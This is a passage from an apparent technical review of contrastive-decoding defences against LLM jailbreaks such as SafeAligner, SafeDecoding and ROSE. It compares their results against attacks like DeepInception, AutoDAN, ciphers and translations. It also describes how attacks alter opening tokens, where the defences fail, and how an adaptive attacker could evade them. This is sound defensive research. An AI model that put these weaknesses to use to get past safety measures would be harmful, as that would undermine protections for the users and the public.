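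Zhao, Yang and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model with the safe 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, and found a larger divergence than with the safe 7-billion version. They take this as a sign that the stronger model resists harmful input better. But one would expect a larger divergence anyway, because the harmful model started as a copy of the smaller one, and models of different sizes differ in many ways unrelated to safety.

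*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes an explanation for why refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. A base model tends to continue a text in the way it began, so after "I cannot" it already gives the rest of a refusal a high probability, and training has little left to change there. For the loss −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token, the slope with respect to that token's logit is p − 1. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.01, the slope is −0.99 and the training signal is strong. If it gives a later word in the refusal a probability of 0.95, the slope is only −0.05. The paper derives a general result of this kind for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, assuming the model is consistent in this sense.

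The same reasoning may explain why harmful fine-tuning also changes the first few tokens most. The loss terms for later tokens have little effect if the model would have written those tokens anyway.

A token's position can also make it look more important than it is. If the divergence is large at the start of every answer, any word that often comes first will seem to be a strong sign of harm or safety. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the effect of a token from the effect of its position when comparing a base model with and without extra context in its prompt. It first finds the average divergence at each position. For each token, it averages those values over the positions where the token appears, then subtracts the result from the token's own average divergence. If the average divergence for "Sure" is 2.1 and the average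 for all tokens at the same positions is 2.0, only 0.1 is due to the word itself. The same calculation with the Sentinel and the Intruder would show how much of the divergence at "Sure" remains after accounting for its position.

Newer forms of safety training can make the aligned and unaligned models diverge later in the answer. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a defence for multi-turn conversations, the model writes an assessment before a token that marks its decision. The divergence extends across the assessment, peaks near the decision token and then fades, so a correction that stopped after two tokens would miss most of it. This pattern fits the idea that the divergence tracks the choice between refusing and complying, wherever in the answer the model makes that choice.

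Reasoning models may show a more persistent difference. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method that trains such models to use their own reasoning for safety, reports that on safety data the trained model diverges strongly from the base model throughout the reasoning and the final answer, while on general data it diverges very little. The comparison is with a base model, and a harmful-output model made from the same system might differ from the trained model at other points. Still, the result makes Llama-2 a doubtful guide to where current models' preferences will diverge.

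### Comparing a base model with its aligned version

Many developers publish a model both before and after safety training, so researchers can compare the two without any harmful fine-tuning. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, use almost the same subtraction as SafeAligner. They took harmful questions from a public dataset and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write a safe response to each. At every position in those responses, they subtracted the base model's probability for each token from the aligned model's, then averaged the differences over all positions and questions.

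The ten tokens with the highest averages were "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Most of these are common in English refusals. The method makes this rather likely, because it uses only text that the aligned model wrote while responding safely. The averages therefore reflect what a refusal usually contains and can't be used to identify which tokens lead to a harmful answer.

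Wang and colleagues then added 5 to the logits of the top 50 tokens at every step while the base model answered harmful questions. This lowered the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while the same change to 50 random tokens resulted in a rate of 35.0%. When they blocked the top 50 tokens entirely, the rate rose to 41.5%, compared with 34.0% when they blocked random tokens.

The first result is weaker evidence than it seems. Adding 5 to a logit multiplies the token's odds by about 148. With common tokens such as "I" and the comma, this could easily turn an answer into a string of apologies or nonsense, either of which would count as safe. Most random tokens are so rare that the same change makes no visible difference, so a fairer control would have used random tokens that were just as common. The second result is more informative because blocking these tokens left most safe responses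 safe. An increase of 8 percentage points seems too small to support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the model cannot make good use of other words to refuse.

They also tracked the tokens while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mixture of maths problems and harmful examples. Both the model's average confidence in the tokens and its safety score fell during training. This links the two kinds of contrast, since harmful fine-tuning seems to lower the probability of the same refusal words that safety training had made more likely. The result doesn't show which tokens become more likely instead.

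Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, examined tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. On harmful questions, the divergence between the base and aligned Llama models was about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at late ones. The tokens that the base model favoured were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, and very few were explicitly harmful. The token analysis compared a Llama-3.1 base model with an aligned Llama-3 model, so some of the differences may come from the change of version.

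So much punctuation probably appears because developers teach a base model a certain format and tone, as well as refusal, when they turn it into an assistant. *ShallowDefend* has an extreme case, where its aligned and unaligned models both differ sharply from the base model from the first token onwards, because they begin with an assessment while the base model starts to answer immediately. Two helpers fine-tuned from the same model should give a cleaner comparison, provided that their training answers are alike in length and style.

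Even so, Bach and colleagues found that penalising the tokens favoured by the base model works as a defence. They tested it against an attack that supplies the first four tokens of a harmful answer, and its success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Their penalty was

penalty(v) = α × (logit of v in the base model − logit of v in the aligned model)

and they subtracted it from the token's logit before choosing the next token. Since logits are on a logarithmic scale, this gives rare tokens much more influence than SafeAligner's subtraction does. A token with a probability of 0.01 in one model and 0.0001 in the other has a difference of less than 0.01 in probability, but of 4.6 in logarithm. For "I" in the worked example, with 0.88 and 0.04, the difference in logarithm is only 3.1.

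The penalty may reduce the quality of long answers. With it, the divergence from the base model rose to 10.0 at early positions and was still 6.0 at late ones. If the scale uses natural logarithms, a divergence of 10 means that the chosen tokens are typically around 22,000 times more probable under the corrected model than under the base model, which is a large shift for a model that should still write normal English. Most scores on nine standard benchmarks changed by no more than two points, but most of those benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, where punctuation and formatting hardly matter. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), who present *CARE*, a method that monitors answers as the model writes them, warn that contrastive decoding often forces a severe trade-off between safety and quality.

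Publishing both a base model and its safety-trained version also creates a risk. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers can exploit the difference between the two models to obtain harmful text.

### Comparing two prompts on one model

A third kind of contrast uses a single model with two opposed prompts. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, run the model once with a prompt that encourages refusal and once with a prompt that encourages compliance, and combine the results:

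combined logit = safe logit − α × adversarial logit

The researchers set α to 0.5 because safety first rose and then fell as α increased. The prompts are *soft prompts*, lists of numbers that enter the model where word representations normally would. They started with written prompts and adjusted the numbers using responses to 100 safe and 100 unsafe instructions. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

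This formula has a flaw similar to the one in SafeAligner's softmax. If the two prompts produce identical logits, the subtraction halves them, which flattens the probabilities without changing the order of the tokens. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also used greedy decoding, so the flaw did not affect their results.

Across seven models and five sets of harmful questions, the average share of harmless responses was 71.4% with a written safe prompt and no contrast. It rose to 84.4% with two opposed written prompts and to 92.4% with the optimised ones. Models with little or no safety training improved the most. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which already gave harmless responses 92.4% of the time, improved by 4.8 percentage points.

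The researchers also tried two real jailbreak prompts on the Mistral model. The attack success rate fell from 78% to 23% with one based on role-play, and from 41% to 2% with one that discourages the usual forms of refusal. They suggest that the method works because the adversarial prompt is itself a kind of jailbreak, so subtracting its effects also removes some of the effects of other jailbreaks. A model under this prompt is closer to a jailbroken one than the Intruder is, because its weights are unchanged. But the adversarial prompt is a soft prompt, which no user could type. Two jailbreaks on one model are also not much evidence.

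Ablations by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues give the best indication of how much the harmful half of a contrast contributes. The researchers used two models trained without safety examples and replaced one of the two optimised prompts with no prompt. The figures are the share of harmless responses on three sets of questions.

| Contrast | Llama-2 without safety training | Llama-3 without safety training |
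|---|---|---|
| Safe prompt minus adversarial prompt | 96%, 93%, 95% | 98%, 100%, 100% |
| Safe prompt minus no prompt | 92%, 78%, 68% | 97%, 97%, 98% |
| No prompt minus adversarial prompt | 18%, 19%, 15% | 23%, 10%, 19% |

Without the safe prompt, the contrast almost completely failed. Subtracting harmful preferences works by uncovering a model's tendency to refuse, so it does little for a model that has no such tendency. Without the adversarial prompt, the Llama-3 model lost at most 3 percentage points, while the Llama-2 model lost 4 to 27.

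These two models already comply with many harmful requests without a prompt, so the middle row still compares a safe model with a fairly harmful one. A well-aligned target would mostly refuse without a prompt, so a contrast with it would provide much less information about compliance. SafeAligner's ablations don't include an equivalent test, such as replacing the Intruder with a base model or with the target under a harmful prompt. The Llama-3 results suggest that an ordinary model without safety training might do almost as well in that role as one deliberately made harmful.

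## Which jailbreak attacks the harmful model's preferences counter

If the tokens the Intruder favours are the ones that jailbreaks bring out, suppressing those tokens should stop jailbreaks of every kind. SafeAligner's scores against five attacks are a rough test of this. The defence worked well against most of them, but its results were less consistent when the request was in a cipher or a foreign language. The scores also combine two effects, because the defence adds the Sentinel's preferences while subtracting the Intruder's.

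### Results by attack

Huang and colleagues chose attacks of all three types. Jailbroken applies 27 prompt templates, and DeepInception prompts the model to write a story whose characters invent further stories. Multi-Language translates the request into one of nine languages, from Italian to Javanese. Cipher puts it in Morse code, a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to develop prompts for a particular model. For the first four attacks, the researchers combined every template, language or code with every AdvBench request and drew 50 of the prompts at random. For AutoDAN, they generated prompts from 50 requests. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 (highly unsafe) to 5 (completely safe). The table gives the average score without a defence and with SafeAligner.

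| Attack | Qwen1.5-7B | Phi-3-small | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 3.76 → 4.92 | 4.52 → 5.00 | 4.76 → 4.92 |
| DeepInception | 1.74 → 4.92 | 3.48 → 5.00 | 4.84 → 5.00 |
| Multi-Language | 1.00 → 3.50 | 2.02 → 4.44 | 5.00 → 4.76 |
| Cipher | 1.44 → 2.96 | 1.44 → 4.71 | 2.98 → 5.00 |
| AutoDAN | 1.20 → 4.92 | 4.28 → 4.96 | 4.27 → 4.92 |
| Average | 1.83 → 4.24 | 3.15 → 4.82 | 4.37 → 4.92 |

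Qwen is the most informative target because it had the weakest safeguards. Three attacks almost completely failed against the defended model, which averaged 4.92 out of 5 over 50 answers. The two encoding attacks, Multi-Language and Cipher, still worked fairly often. Simpler defences did better against both. Asking Qwen to check its own answer scored 4.20 on Multi-Language, and having it paraphrase the request first scored 3.70 on Cipher.

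Llama-3 was already so safe without the defence that its results provide little evidence of whether the defence works, except on Cipher. Its fall from 5.00 to 4.76 on Multi-Language could come from three answers dropping from 5 to 1. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of an average over 50 answers is 1.5/√50, or about 0.21, so small differences in the table mean very little. Fifty prompts over nine languages leave only five or six per language, too few to show whether the defence fails in Javanese but works in Italian. Some averages, such as 4.71, cannot come from 50 whole-number scores, so GPT-4 probably left a few answers unscored.

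The Cipher scores are the hardest to interpret. GPT-4 is instructed to give a 3 to answers that are neither safe nor unsafe, or whose intent is unclear, so an average near 3 may reflect a mixture of harmful answers and refusals, or a lot of nonsense. In the appendix to *SafeAligner*, the undefended model responds to a Cipher prompt in Llama-3's format with ASCII codes that decode to "User: How to ensure personal safety?", a harmless question copied from an example in the prompt. The defended model refuses. Part of Llama-3's rise from 2.98 to 5.00 may therefore come from refusals replacing nonsense rather than replacing harmful answers.

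### How well the pattern fits the token claim

AutoDAN fits the claim best. The AutoDAN prompt in the appendix tells the model to begin its answer with "Sure", a typical opening for a model trained on harmful answers, and on Qwen the defence gained more against AutoDAN than against any other attack. Encoding attacks should be harder to counter this way. The Intruder was apparently trained on English answers, but the answer to an encoding attack may begin with a Thai word or a number, in which case suppressing "Sure" would make no difference.

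DeepInception and Phi-3 fit less well. The example DeepInception answer opens with a heading for the first layer of the story, much like "Chapter" in the worked example, where the correction narrowly failed. Yet the defence stopped nearly all DeepInception attacks. On Cipher, Phi-3 and Qwen both scored 1.44 without the defence, but with it Phi-3 reached 4.71 and Qwen only 2.96. Since the attack was about equally strong against both targets, the helpers may well explain the difference. Phi-3's helpers might have recognised encoded requests that Qwen's helpers did not. If so, Qwen did worse on Cipher because its helpers failed to understand the prompt, and its result is weaker evidence about which tokens a jailbreak brings out.

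### How much could the Sentinel do alone?

The success against DeepInception has two possible explanations, which an invented example can separate. Suppose the target gives the story's heading a probability of 0.90 and "I", the start of a refusal, 0.02. The Intruder gives them the same probabilities, while the Sentinel favors refusal and gives them 0.05 and 0.90. With α at 0.5, the full correction scores the heading 0.025 and "I" 0.45, so the target refuses. Without the Intruder, the heading scores 0.475 and "I" 0.46, so the attack succeeds. The refusal in this example therefore depends on the Intruder.

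At an α of 0.6, however, the Sentinel is enough without the Intruder, since "I" then scores 0.55 and the heading 0.39. Huang and colleagues used 0.6 in some of their experiments, so a sufficiently confident Sentinel could account for all of the refusals at that strength. They do not report a run without the Intruder. They decided against using the Sentinel directly because it loses much of its general ability, but that applies to a Sentinel that answers in place of the target. A mixture of the two might lose much less.

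The nearest comparison in their results is with *SafeDecoding*. Its formula, with P_E for the probabilities of its safety-trained expert, is

P(v) = P_T(v) + α [P_E(v) − P_T(v)] = (1 − α) P_T(v) + α P_E(v)

SafeDecoding is SafeAligner's mixture without the Intruder. It averaged 2.39 on Qwen, against 4.24 for SafeAligner. SafeAligner led by 3.75 points on AutoDAN, 2.50 on Multi-Language, 1.68 on Jailbroken and 1.38 on DeepInception. SafeDecoding was slightly ahead on Cipher, with 3.02 against 2.96. The averages were closer on Phi-3 (4.02 for SafeDecoding against 4.82) and Llama-3 (4.79 against 4.92). The Intruder might explain the difference on Qwen, especially as it is largest for AutoDAN.

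But the two defences also differ in other ways, any of which might explain SafeDecoding's lower scores. SafeDecoding's expert was trained on the original model's own refusals to 36 queries, while the Sentinel was trained on GPT-4's answers to 628 queries and had a system prompt that encouraged safety. SafeDecoding also chooses only among tokens that rank highly in both models, and it corrects only the first few tokens of an answer. Against AutoDAN on Qwen, it scored 1.17, no better than the 1.20 without a defence, so the expert may have complied with the attack or refused too weakly to affect the outcome.

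SafeDecoding may also subtract harmful preferences. When α exceeds 1, which its formula allows, the target's weight is negative. At 1.5, for example, the score is 1.5 P_E(v) − 0.5 P_T(v). A successfully jailbroken target favours the tokens of a harmful answer, so subtracting its probabilities has much the same effect as subtracting an Intruder's. Huang and colleagues' description of this baseline gives no value for α.

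A controlled comparison would keep the target, the Sentinel, the prompts and the judge the same, and change only what the defence subtracts:

- nothing, which leaves (1 − α) P_T + α P_S;
- a placebo helper, trained on long harmless answers written by the same fine-tuned Llama-3 that wrote the Intruder's data;
- the Sentinel's original model under a harmful system prompt;
- the Intruder.

Researchers would need to choose α separately for each version so that all four refused the same share of harmless requests. Otherwise, the most cautious version would probably score best. If subtracting nothing worked as well as subtracting the Intruder, the protection would be coming from the Sentinel alone. If subtracting the placebo worked as well, the benefit would be coming from differences in length or style. The results would support the token claim only if subtracting the Intruder worked clearly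 better than both, and its advantage over the harmful system prompt would show what fine-tuning adds. A few hundred prompts per attack, balanced across languages and ciphers, would make the results much easier to interpret than 50 would.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues came closest to this with the ablations of their two-prompt defence. Removing the harmful prompt mattered for one model and hardly at all for the other. Replacing the optimised harmful prompt with an ordinary written one lowered the share of harmless responses by 5 to 9 percentage points for the Llama-2 model and by 1 to 3 for the Llama-3 model, so even the ordinary prompt kept most of the benefit. These tests used plain harmful requests, and a contrast that works on those could fail on a jailbreak that changes how the answer begins.

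A defence can also work without a harmful model. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the tokens that begin an aligned model's refusals and reports that they are very similar across harmful requests. The defence makes the model start its response with one such token, which tends to lead to a refusal when the request is harmful. This makes it more plausible that the Sentinel's preference for "I" accounts for much of SafeAligner's effect.

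### What real attacks do to the first token

The token claim is easier to test without a defence, by recording the target's probabilities while a jailbreak is succeeding and checking whether the Intruder favours the same tokens. SafeDecoding reports only the first step, for Vicuna-7B under GCG, a prompt-optimisation attack that adds a string of odd words. "Sure" had by far the highest probability, but "I", "Sorry" and "As" were still among the top candidates. This supports the claim for GCG, but the result was expected because the attack selects its strings for exactly this effect.

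Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, measured the change for 1,000 randomly chosen benign and attacked prompts. They used *entropy*, the sum of −p log p over all tokens, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.20, and four tokens with probabilities of 0.25 each have an entropy of 1.39. Benign prompts usually gave one or two likely first tokens, while attacked prompts gave more and so had higher entropy. The attacks also lowered the logits, but an equal shift in every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the entropy is the more useful result here.

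This poses a problem for a stand-in that puts most of its probability on one opening. Subtracting the stand-in would remove one candidate opening and leave the target with several others, unless the jailbreak prompt spread the stand-in's probabilities in the same way. The evidence is limited, though, because it compares attacked prompts with benign requests rather than refused harmful ones, so it doesn't show which tokens an attack makes more likely. Automated searches also produced nearly all the attack prompts. For Llama 2, Candogan and colleagues used only GCG and AutoDAN, and no model was tested on ciphers or translations.

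*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) covers the widest range of attacks. Kumar and Ahuja started from 10,800 jailbreak prompts made with 35 methods and kept the cases in which a model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak. The two responses began with the same word in 102 of 1,018 cases for Llama-3.1-8B (10.0%) and in 82 of 1,504 for Gemma-2-2B (5.5%). A successful jailbreak therefore nearly always changes the first word, as the token claim requires. But the new word could be "Sure", "Chapter" or a number, and only "Sure" obviously matches the Intruder.

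The exceptions, which came mostly from a few methods, would be hard for SafeAligner to handle. In one, the model begins with an ordinary refusal and then answers anyway. In another, the response is a numbered set of short texts that starts with the Roman numeral "I". A correction that raises the score of "I" would make both openings more likely. To stop the harmful part, the correction would have to continue well past the first two tokens, and by then the two helpers' predictions may hardly differ. Huang and colleagues noticed that models sometimes refuse at first and produce harmful content later, which was one of their reasons for scoring safety instead of reporting a success rate.

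### Tests on newer models

A later paper, *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), independently tested a related defence, ROSE, as a baseline for its own. ROSE subtracts the preferences that a model shows under a harmful system prompt. The table shows the percentage of attacks that failed, first without a defence and then with ROSE. AIM is a role-play prompt, and ReNeLLM hides the request inside another scenario.

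| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 57 → 100 | 92 → 99 | 6 → 7 |
| Jailbroken | 61 → 85 | 46 → 58 | 57 → 67 |
| ReNeLLM | 37 → 85 | 3 → 0 | 27 → 87 |
| GCG | 60 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 90 → 100 |
| AutoDAN | 30 → 83 | 47 → 52 | 31 → 50 |
| Multilingual | 22 → 61 | 14 → 12 | 1 → 20 |
| Cipher | 0 → 51 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 25 |

Encoding attacks again often succeeded, but the target model seems to matter more than the type of attack. ROSE's harmful contrast improved Llama's results by 24 to 53 percentage points on every attack, including Cipher, but barely helped Qwen against any attack except Jailbroken. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of jailbreak defences, lists a related limitation of SecDecoding, a contrastive defence from 2025, which is its dependence on the quality of its fine-tuned auxiliary model.

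These results may somewhat understate how well ROSE works, because Dang and colleagues were proposing a rival method and had little reason to make a baseline perform as well as it could. Their method, which adjusts the model's internal activations, stopped at least 97% of Cipher attacks on all three models, so a defence can stop these attacks. However, several of the other baselines did as badly as ROSE or worse.

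None of these experiments used an *adaptive attack*, one designed with the defence in mind. Dang and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. Huang and colleagues generated their AutoDAN prompts for each target model, but apparently not for the target with SafeAligner in place. An adaptive attacker could look for openings on which the Sentinel and the Intruder agree, where the correction would have no effect. The score of 4.92 against AutoDAN is therefore weak evidence of how well the defence would resist an attacker who knew how it worked.

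## Whether token preferences transfer to other models

In the results by attack, every target had helper models of its own size. SafeAligner would take less compute if one small Sentinel and Intruder could correct many targets, but that requires their token preferences to transfer to other models. The target could be a larger model from the helpers' own family, one from another family with a different vocabulary, or one trained to refuse by another method. Success within a family is weak evidence of transfer beyond it, because models in a family share a vocabulary and usually much of their training.

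### Small helpers and larger targets

Huang and colleagues used helpers with 0.5 billion parameters to correct four Qwen1.5 targets with 0.5, 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters. With α at 0.6, the safety score rose by more than 25% for all four and by nearly 60% for the 1.8-billion model. They do not state whether these percentages are relative increases or points on a rescaled score. If they are relative, a 25% rise would take the 7-billion model from its undefended average of 1.83 to only about 2.3 out of 5, whereas helpers of its own size took it to 4.24. The small helpers could therefore have protected it far less than the large ones, although the actual rise may have been much larger than 25%.

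Huang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the 7-billion-parameter target and varying the helpers from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Helpers of every size made the target safer than it was without a defence. Safety tended to increase with helper size, though not consistently, and the exception they mention involves the Cipher attack. Larger helpers probably interpret more of the jailbreak prompts correctly, so their token preferences differ more clearly on those prompts.

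From the attacker's side, Zhao, Yang and colleagues found the same small-to-large transfer across five models from three organisations.

Less obvious preferences may not transfer so easily. In *subliminal learning*, a student model trained on a teacher's output picks up a trait that has no apparent connection to that output. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a preference for cats wrote lists of numbers. A student that started as the same model showed the preference 67.7% of the time after training, up from 2.0%. In students of four other sizes from the same family, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

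*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) concludes the opposite, that teacher and student need not share their initial weights, training data, size or architecture. Its experiments used base models instead of chat models, and in one of its two settings the students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, which carry more information than sampled text. Either difference might explain the disagreement. SafeAligner doesn't train its target, and a preference for "I" over "Sure" has an obvious meaning in any English-speaking model. The negative result is more relevant to the small differences in wording that the helpers also learned.

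### Why a strong correction can overrule any target

Suppose the target's favourite token is a, and b is a token that begins a refusal. SafeAligner's mixture picks b over a when

α [D(b) − D(a)] > (1 − α) [P_T(a) − P_T(b)]

The bracket on the right can't exceed 1, however confident the target is, so the correction is certain to succeed once α exceeds 1/(1 + d), where d is D(b) − D(a). In the worked example, D was 0.84 for "I" and −0.82 for "Sure", so d is 1.66 and any α above 0.38 is enough. For "Chapter", D was 0, so d is 0.84 and α must exceed 0.54 for success to be certain.

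At these strengths, the target's size hardly matters, whether it has 0.5 billion parameters or 700 billion. The helpers' token preferences must differ clearly enough on the jailbreak prompt, and the target must continue a refusal once it has begun. Many models do so readily, as the base version of Llama-2 did when Qi and colleagues forced it to begin with an apology.

Huang and colleagues raised α, the strength of the correction, from 0.3 to 0.8 with the 0.5-billion helpers and all four targets. Safety rose steadily while general ability fell, and values between 0.4 and 0.6 tended to give the best compromise. The two smaller targets became much safer at low values of α but lost general ability faster than the two larger ones, which kept fairly high general scores even at high values. A likely reason is that larger models are more confident in their preferred tokens, which makes the bracket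 on the right larger and harder to overcome. This is a guess, because Huang and colleagues don't report the targets' probabilities.

The best range could also differ for another pair of helpers. If they disagreed half as strongly about "I" and "Sure", d would be 0.83 and α would have to exceed 0.55 to guarantee the change. Huang and colleagues suggest adapting fixed helpers to new targets by adjusting α, but that requires measuring safety and general ability again for each target.

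### What a vocabulary mapping loses

SafeAligner needs a shared vocabulary, so a Qwen target needs Qwen helpers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest expanding the vocabulary or mapping tokens between models. How much a mapping would lose depends on the two model families. *TokAlign++* (2026), which replaces one model's vocabulary with another's, compares the vocabulary of Pythia, an older family of open models, with four others and reports overlaps from 6.23% for Gemma to 32.85% for Llama 3. Qwen and Llama vocabularies overlap much more. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports a Jaccard index of 0.643 for them, meaning that about 64% of the tokens found in at least one of the two vocabularies are in both.

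Suppose the Intruder has written "The murderer is the" and gives "gardener" a probability of 0.60, "butler" 0.30 and "cook" 0.10. The target's tokenizer has no single token for "gardener" and splits it into "garden" and "er". A mapping that drops unmatched tokens and rescales the rest would give "butler" 0.75 and "cook" 0.25, so "butler" would wrongly appear to be the Intruder's top prediction. A mapping that keeps only the first piece would give "garden" 0.60, and subtracting it would also suppress sentences about the garden.

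Another approach matches probabilities by rank. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026), which reviews such methods for training one model on another's predictions, notes that this ignores which token each probability belongs to. In SafeAligner, this could penalize refusals instead of harmful answers. The Intruder's 0.86 for "Sure" would go to the target's most probable token, and if that were "I", the start of a refusal, the correction would subtract 0.86 from it.

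Restricting the comparison to shared tokens avoids such errors, but *X-Token* (2026) found that training on the shared vocabulary can suppress tokens outside it, even those critical to the task. Unlikely tokens cause a different problem because, according to *ACTD* (2026), there are so many of them that their low probabilities add up to a substantial amount after mapping. The same paper mapped a teacher's probabilities into another vocabulary and back, and the results differed from the originals.

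A more exact solution is to compare predictions over bytes, the small units in which computers store text, instead of tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to convert each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, so that all models can share a vocabulary of 256 symbols. The method finds every valid sequence of tokens that covers the text so far, then adds up the model's probabilities for those sequences, grouped by the byte that comes next.

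It has to consider whole sequences because a model's predictions depend on where one token ends and the next begins. After "Hello wor", OLMo2-1B gives the token "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, because "world" was always a single token in its training data. After "Hello" alone, it gives "world" a probability of 0.03.

Byte-level comparison would still change how SafeAligner works. "Sure" and "Sorry" begin with the same byte, so a Sentinel that always began with "Sorry" and an Intruder that always began with "Sure" would both output "S" first and differ only at the second byte. The correction would do nothing to stop a target about to begin with "Chapter". With whole tokens, the correction would raise the score of "Sorry" immediately.

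### Transfer between model families

Hayase and colleagues used byte-level prediction to transfer the effects of training between model families. They did this with *proxy-tuning*, which *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) introduced as a way to guide a large model without changing its weights. The method takes the difference between a small model's logits after and before tuning, and adds it to the large model's logits. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) had called a similar difference the "behavior delta". *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) describes the theory behind the method, in which fine-tuning amounts to maximising an implicit reward. Applying the difference to another model therefore assumes that the same reward would suit that model.

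Hayase and colleagues used the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 and its tuned version to guide the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B base | Small tuned OLMo2 | Llama guided by OLMo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (following instructions) | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The guided model did much better than either model alone on the two tests of knowledge and reasoning, but only matched the small model on following instructions. These results suggest that the behaviour came from the small model and the knowledge from the large one. None of these tests measured safety.

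*ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) did test safety. Its defence uses one small safe model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to guide five targets of 7 to 8 billion parameters, four of which have a different vocabulary. At each of the first few steps, it takes the safe model's 50 most probable tokens, converts them to text and re-encodes them in the target's vocabulary. About 12% do not map to a single token in another family's vocabulary, and the default version drops them. The defence mixes the remaining probabilities with the target's own, and a judge picks the safest of three continuations.

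The average refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench and from 25.9% to 76.4% on the standard part of HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. On WildJailbreak, which contains long, elaborate jailbreak prompts, it rose only from 19.5% to 21.0%. These rates come from matching refusal phrases, and scoring by an automated judge also showed only a small improvement on WildJailbreak. For the target trained on financial text, both measures fell, from 42.7% to 33.2% by phrase matching and from 43.2% to 41.4% by the judge, although Chawla and colleagues describe this target as safer.

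Chawla and colleagues attribute the weak result to harmful content that comes after the mixed tokens. The jailbreak may also have worked on the safe model, which would then have no refusal to transfer. Running the safe model alone on WildJailbreak would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, the experiment shows that a preference for refusing plain requests can transfer between model families, but it gives little reason to expect the same under a jailbreak. The experiment also didn't include a harmful-output model, so it can't show whether an Intruder's preferences would transfer.

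The safe model's mistakes also transferred. When it guided Llama-3.1-8B, refusals rose from 5.6% to 40.0% on XSTest, a set of prompts designed to reveal excessive caution. An Intruder from another model family could transfer its own style in the same way.

Researchers have also transferred refusal by editing a model's activations. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) carried a refusal direction from other models to Mistral. In one example, pushing Mistral's activations one way along this direction produced a harmful answer, and pushing them the other way produced a refusal. But internal states can transfer poorly even between models with the same tokenizer. *Ventriloquist LLMs* used one model's internal states to drive another model's output. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored only 1.83 when paired with an 8-billion-parameter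 one that had the same tokenizer, while the best pairs scored 3.9 to 4.7.

### Targets with different safety training

SafeAligner's experiments don't vary the training method separately from the model family. Every target was trained with either direct preference optimisation or proximal policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning, and its helpers came from the same series. To test the training method's effect, the experiments would need several targets that started from one base model and were trained to refuse by different methods, all using the same pair of helpers.

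Chawla and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, because their targets include base models, specialized models that lost much of their safety in later training, and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, which follows instructions but never learned to refuse. The DeepSeek model was the hardest to correct. With six mixed tokens, it began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway. The researchers extended the mixing to 20 tokens, but it still refused only 76.4% of requests across AdvBench and HarmBench, compared with 88.5% to 92.1% for the other targets. A transferred opening that works on one target may therefore fail on another that has learned to answer every question.

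Some evidence suggests that safety training changes more than the opening of a response. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed weights linked to harmful answers from several models, then tested them with their refusals disabled and a harmful opening supplied. Fully safety-trained models produced far fewer harmful answers. Mistral-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, either still produced harmful answers or lost much of its general ability. Harmful token preferences might therefore be organised differently in the two kinds of model, but the experiment didn't compare the preferences directly.

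Later versions of the same model may also diverge. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) applied the weight changes from fine-tuning one version of a model to another version, which worked best when the two versions' weights were close. SafeAligner adds probabilities and doesn't change the weights, so it might work across larger differences. Still, a pair of helpers that suits a model today may need to be tested again after the model is updated.

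### Steering a target and predicting it

Successful transfer in these experiments means that the helpers can push a target from complying to refusing. The transfer claim also requires that the tokens the Intruder favours are those the target would favour under a jailbreak. The inequality for α explains why steering can succeed when this is false. With α at 0.55 in the worked example, the target refuses both the prompt with the odd string and the request for a story. The Intruder shares the target's preference for "Sure" after the odd string, but not its preference for "Chapter" after the story request.

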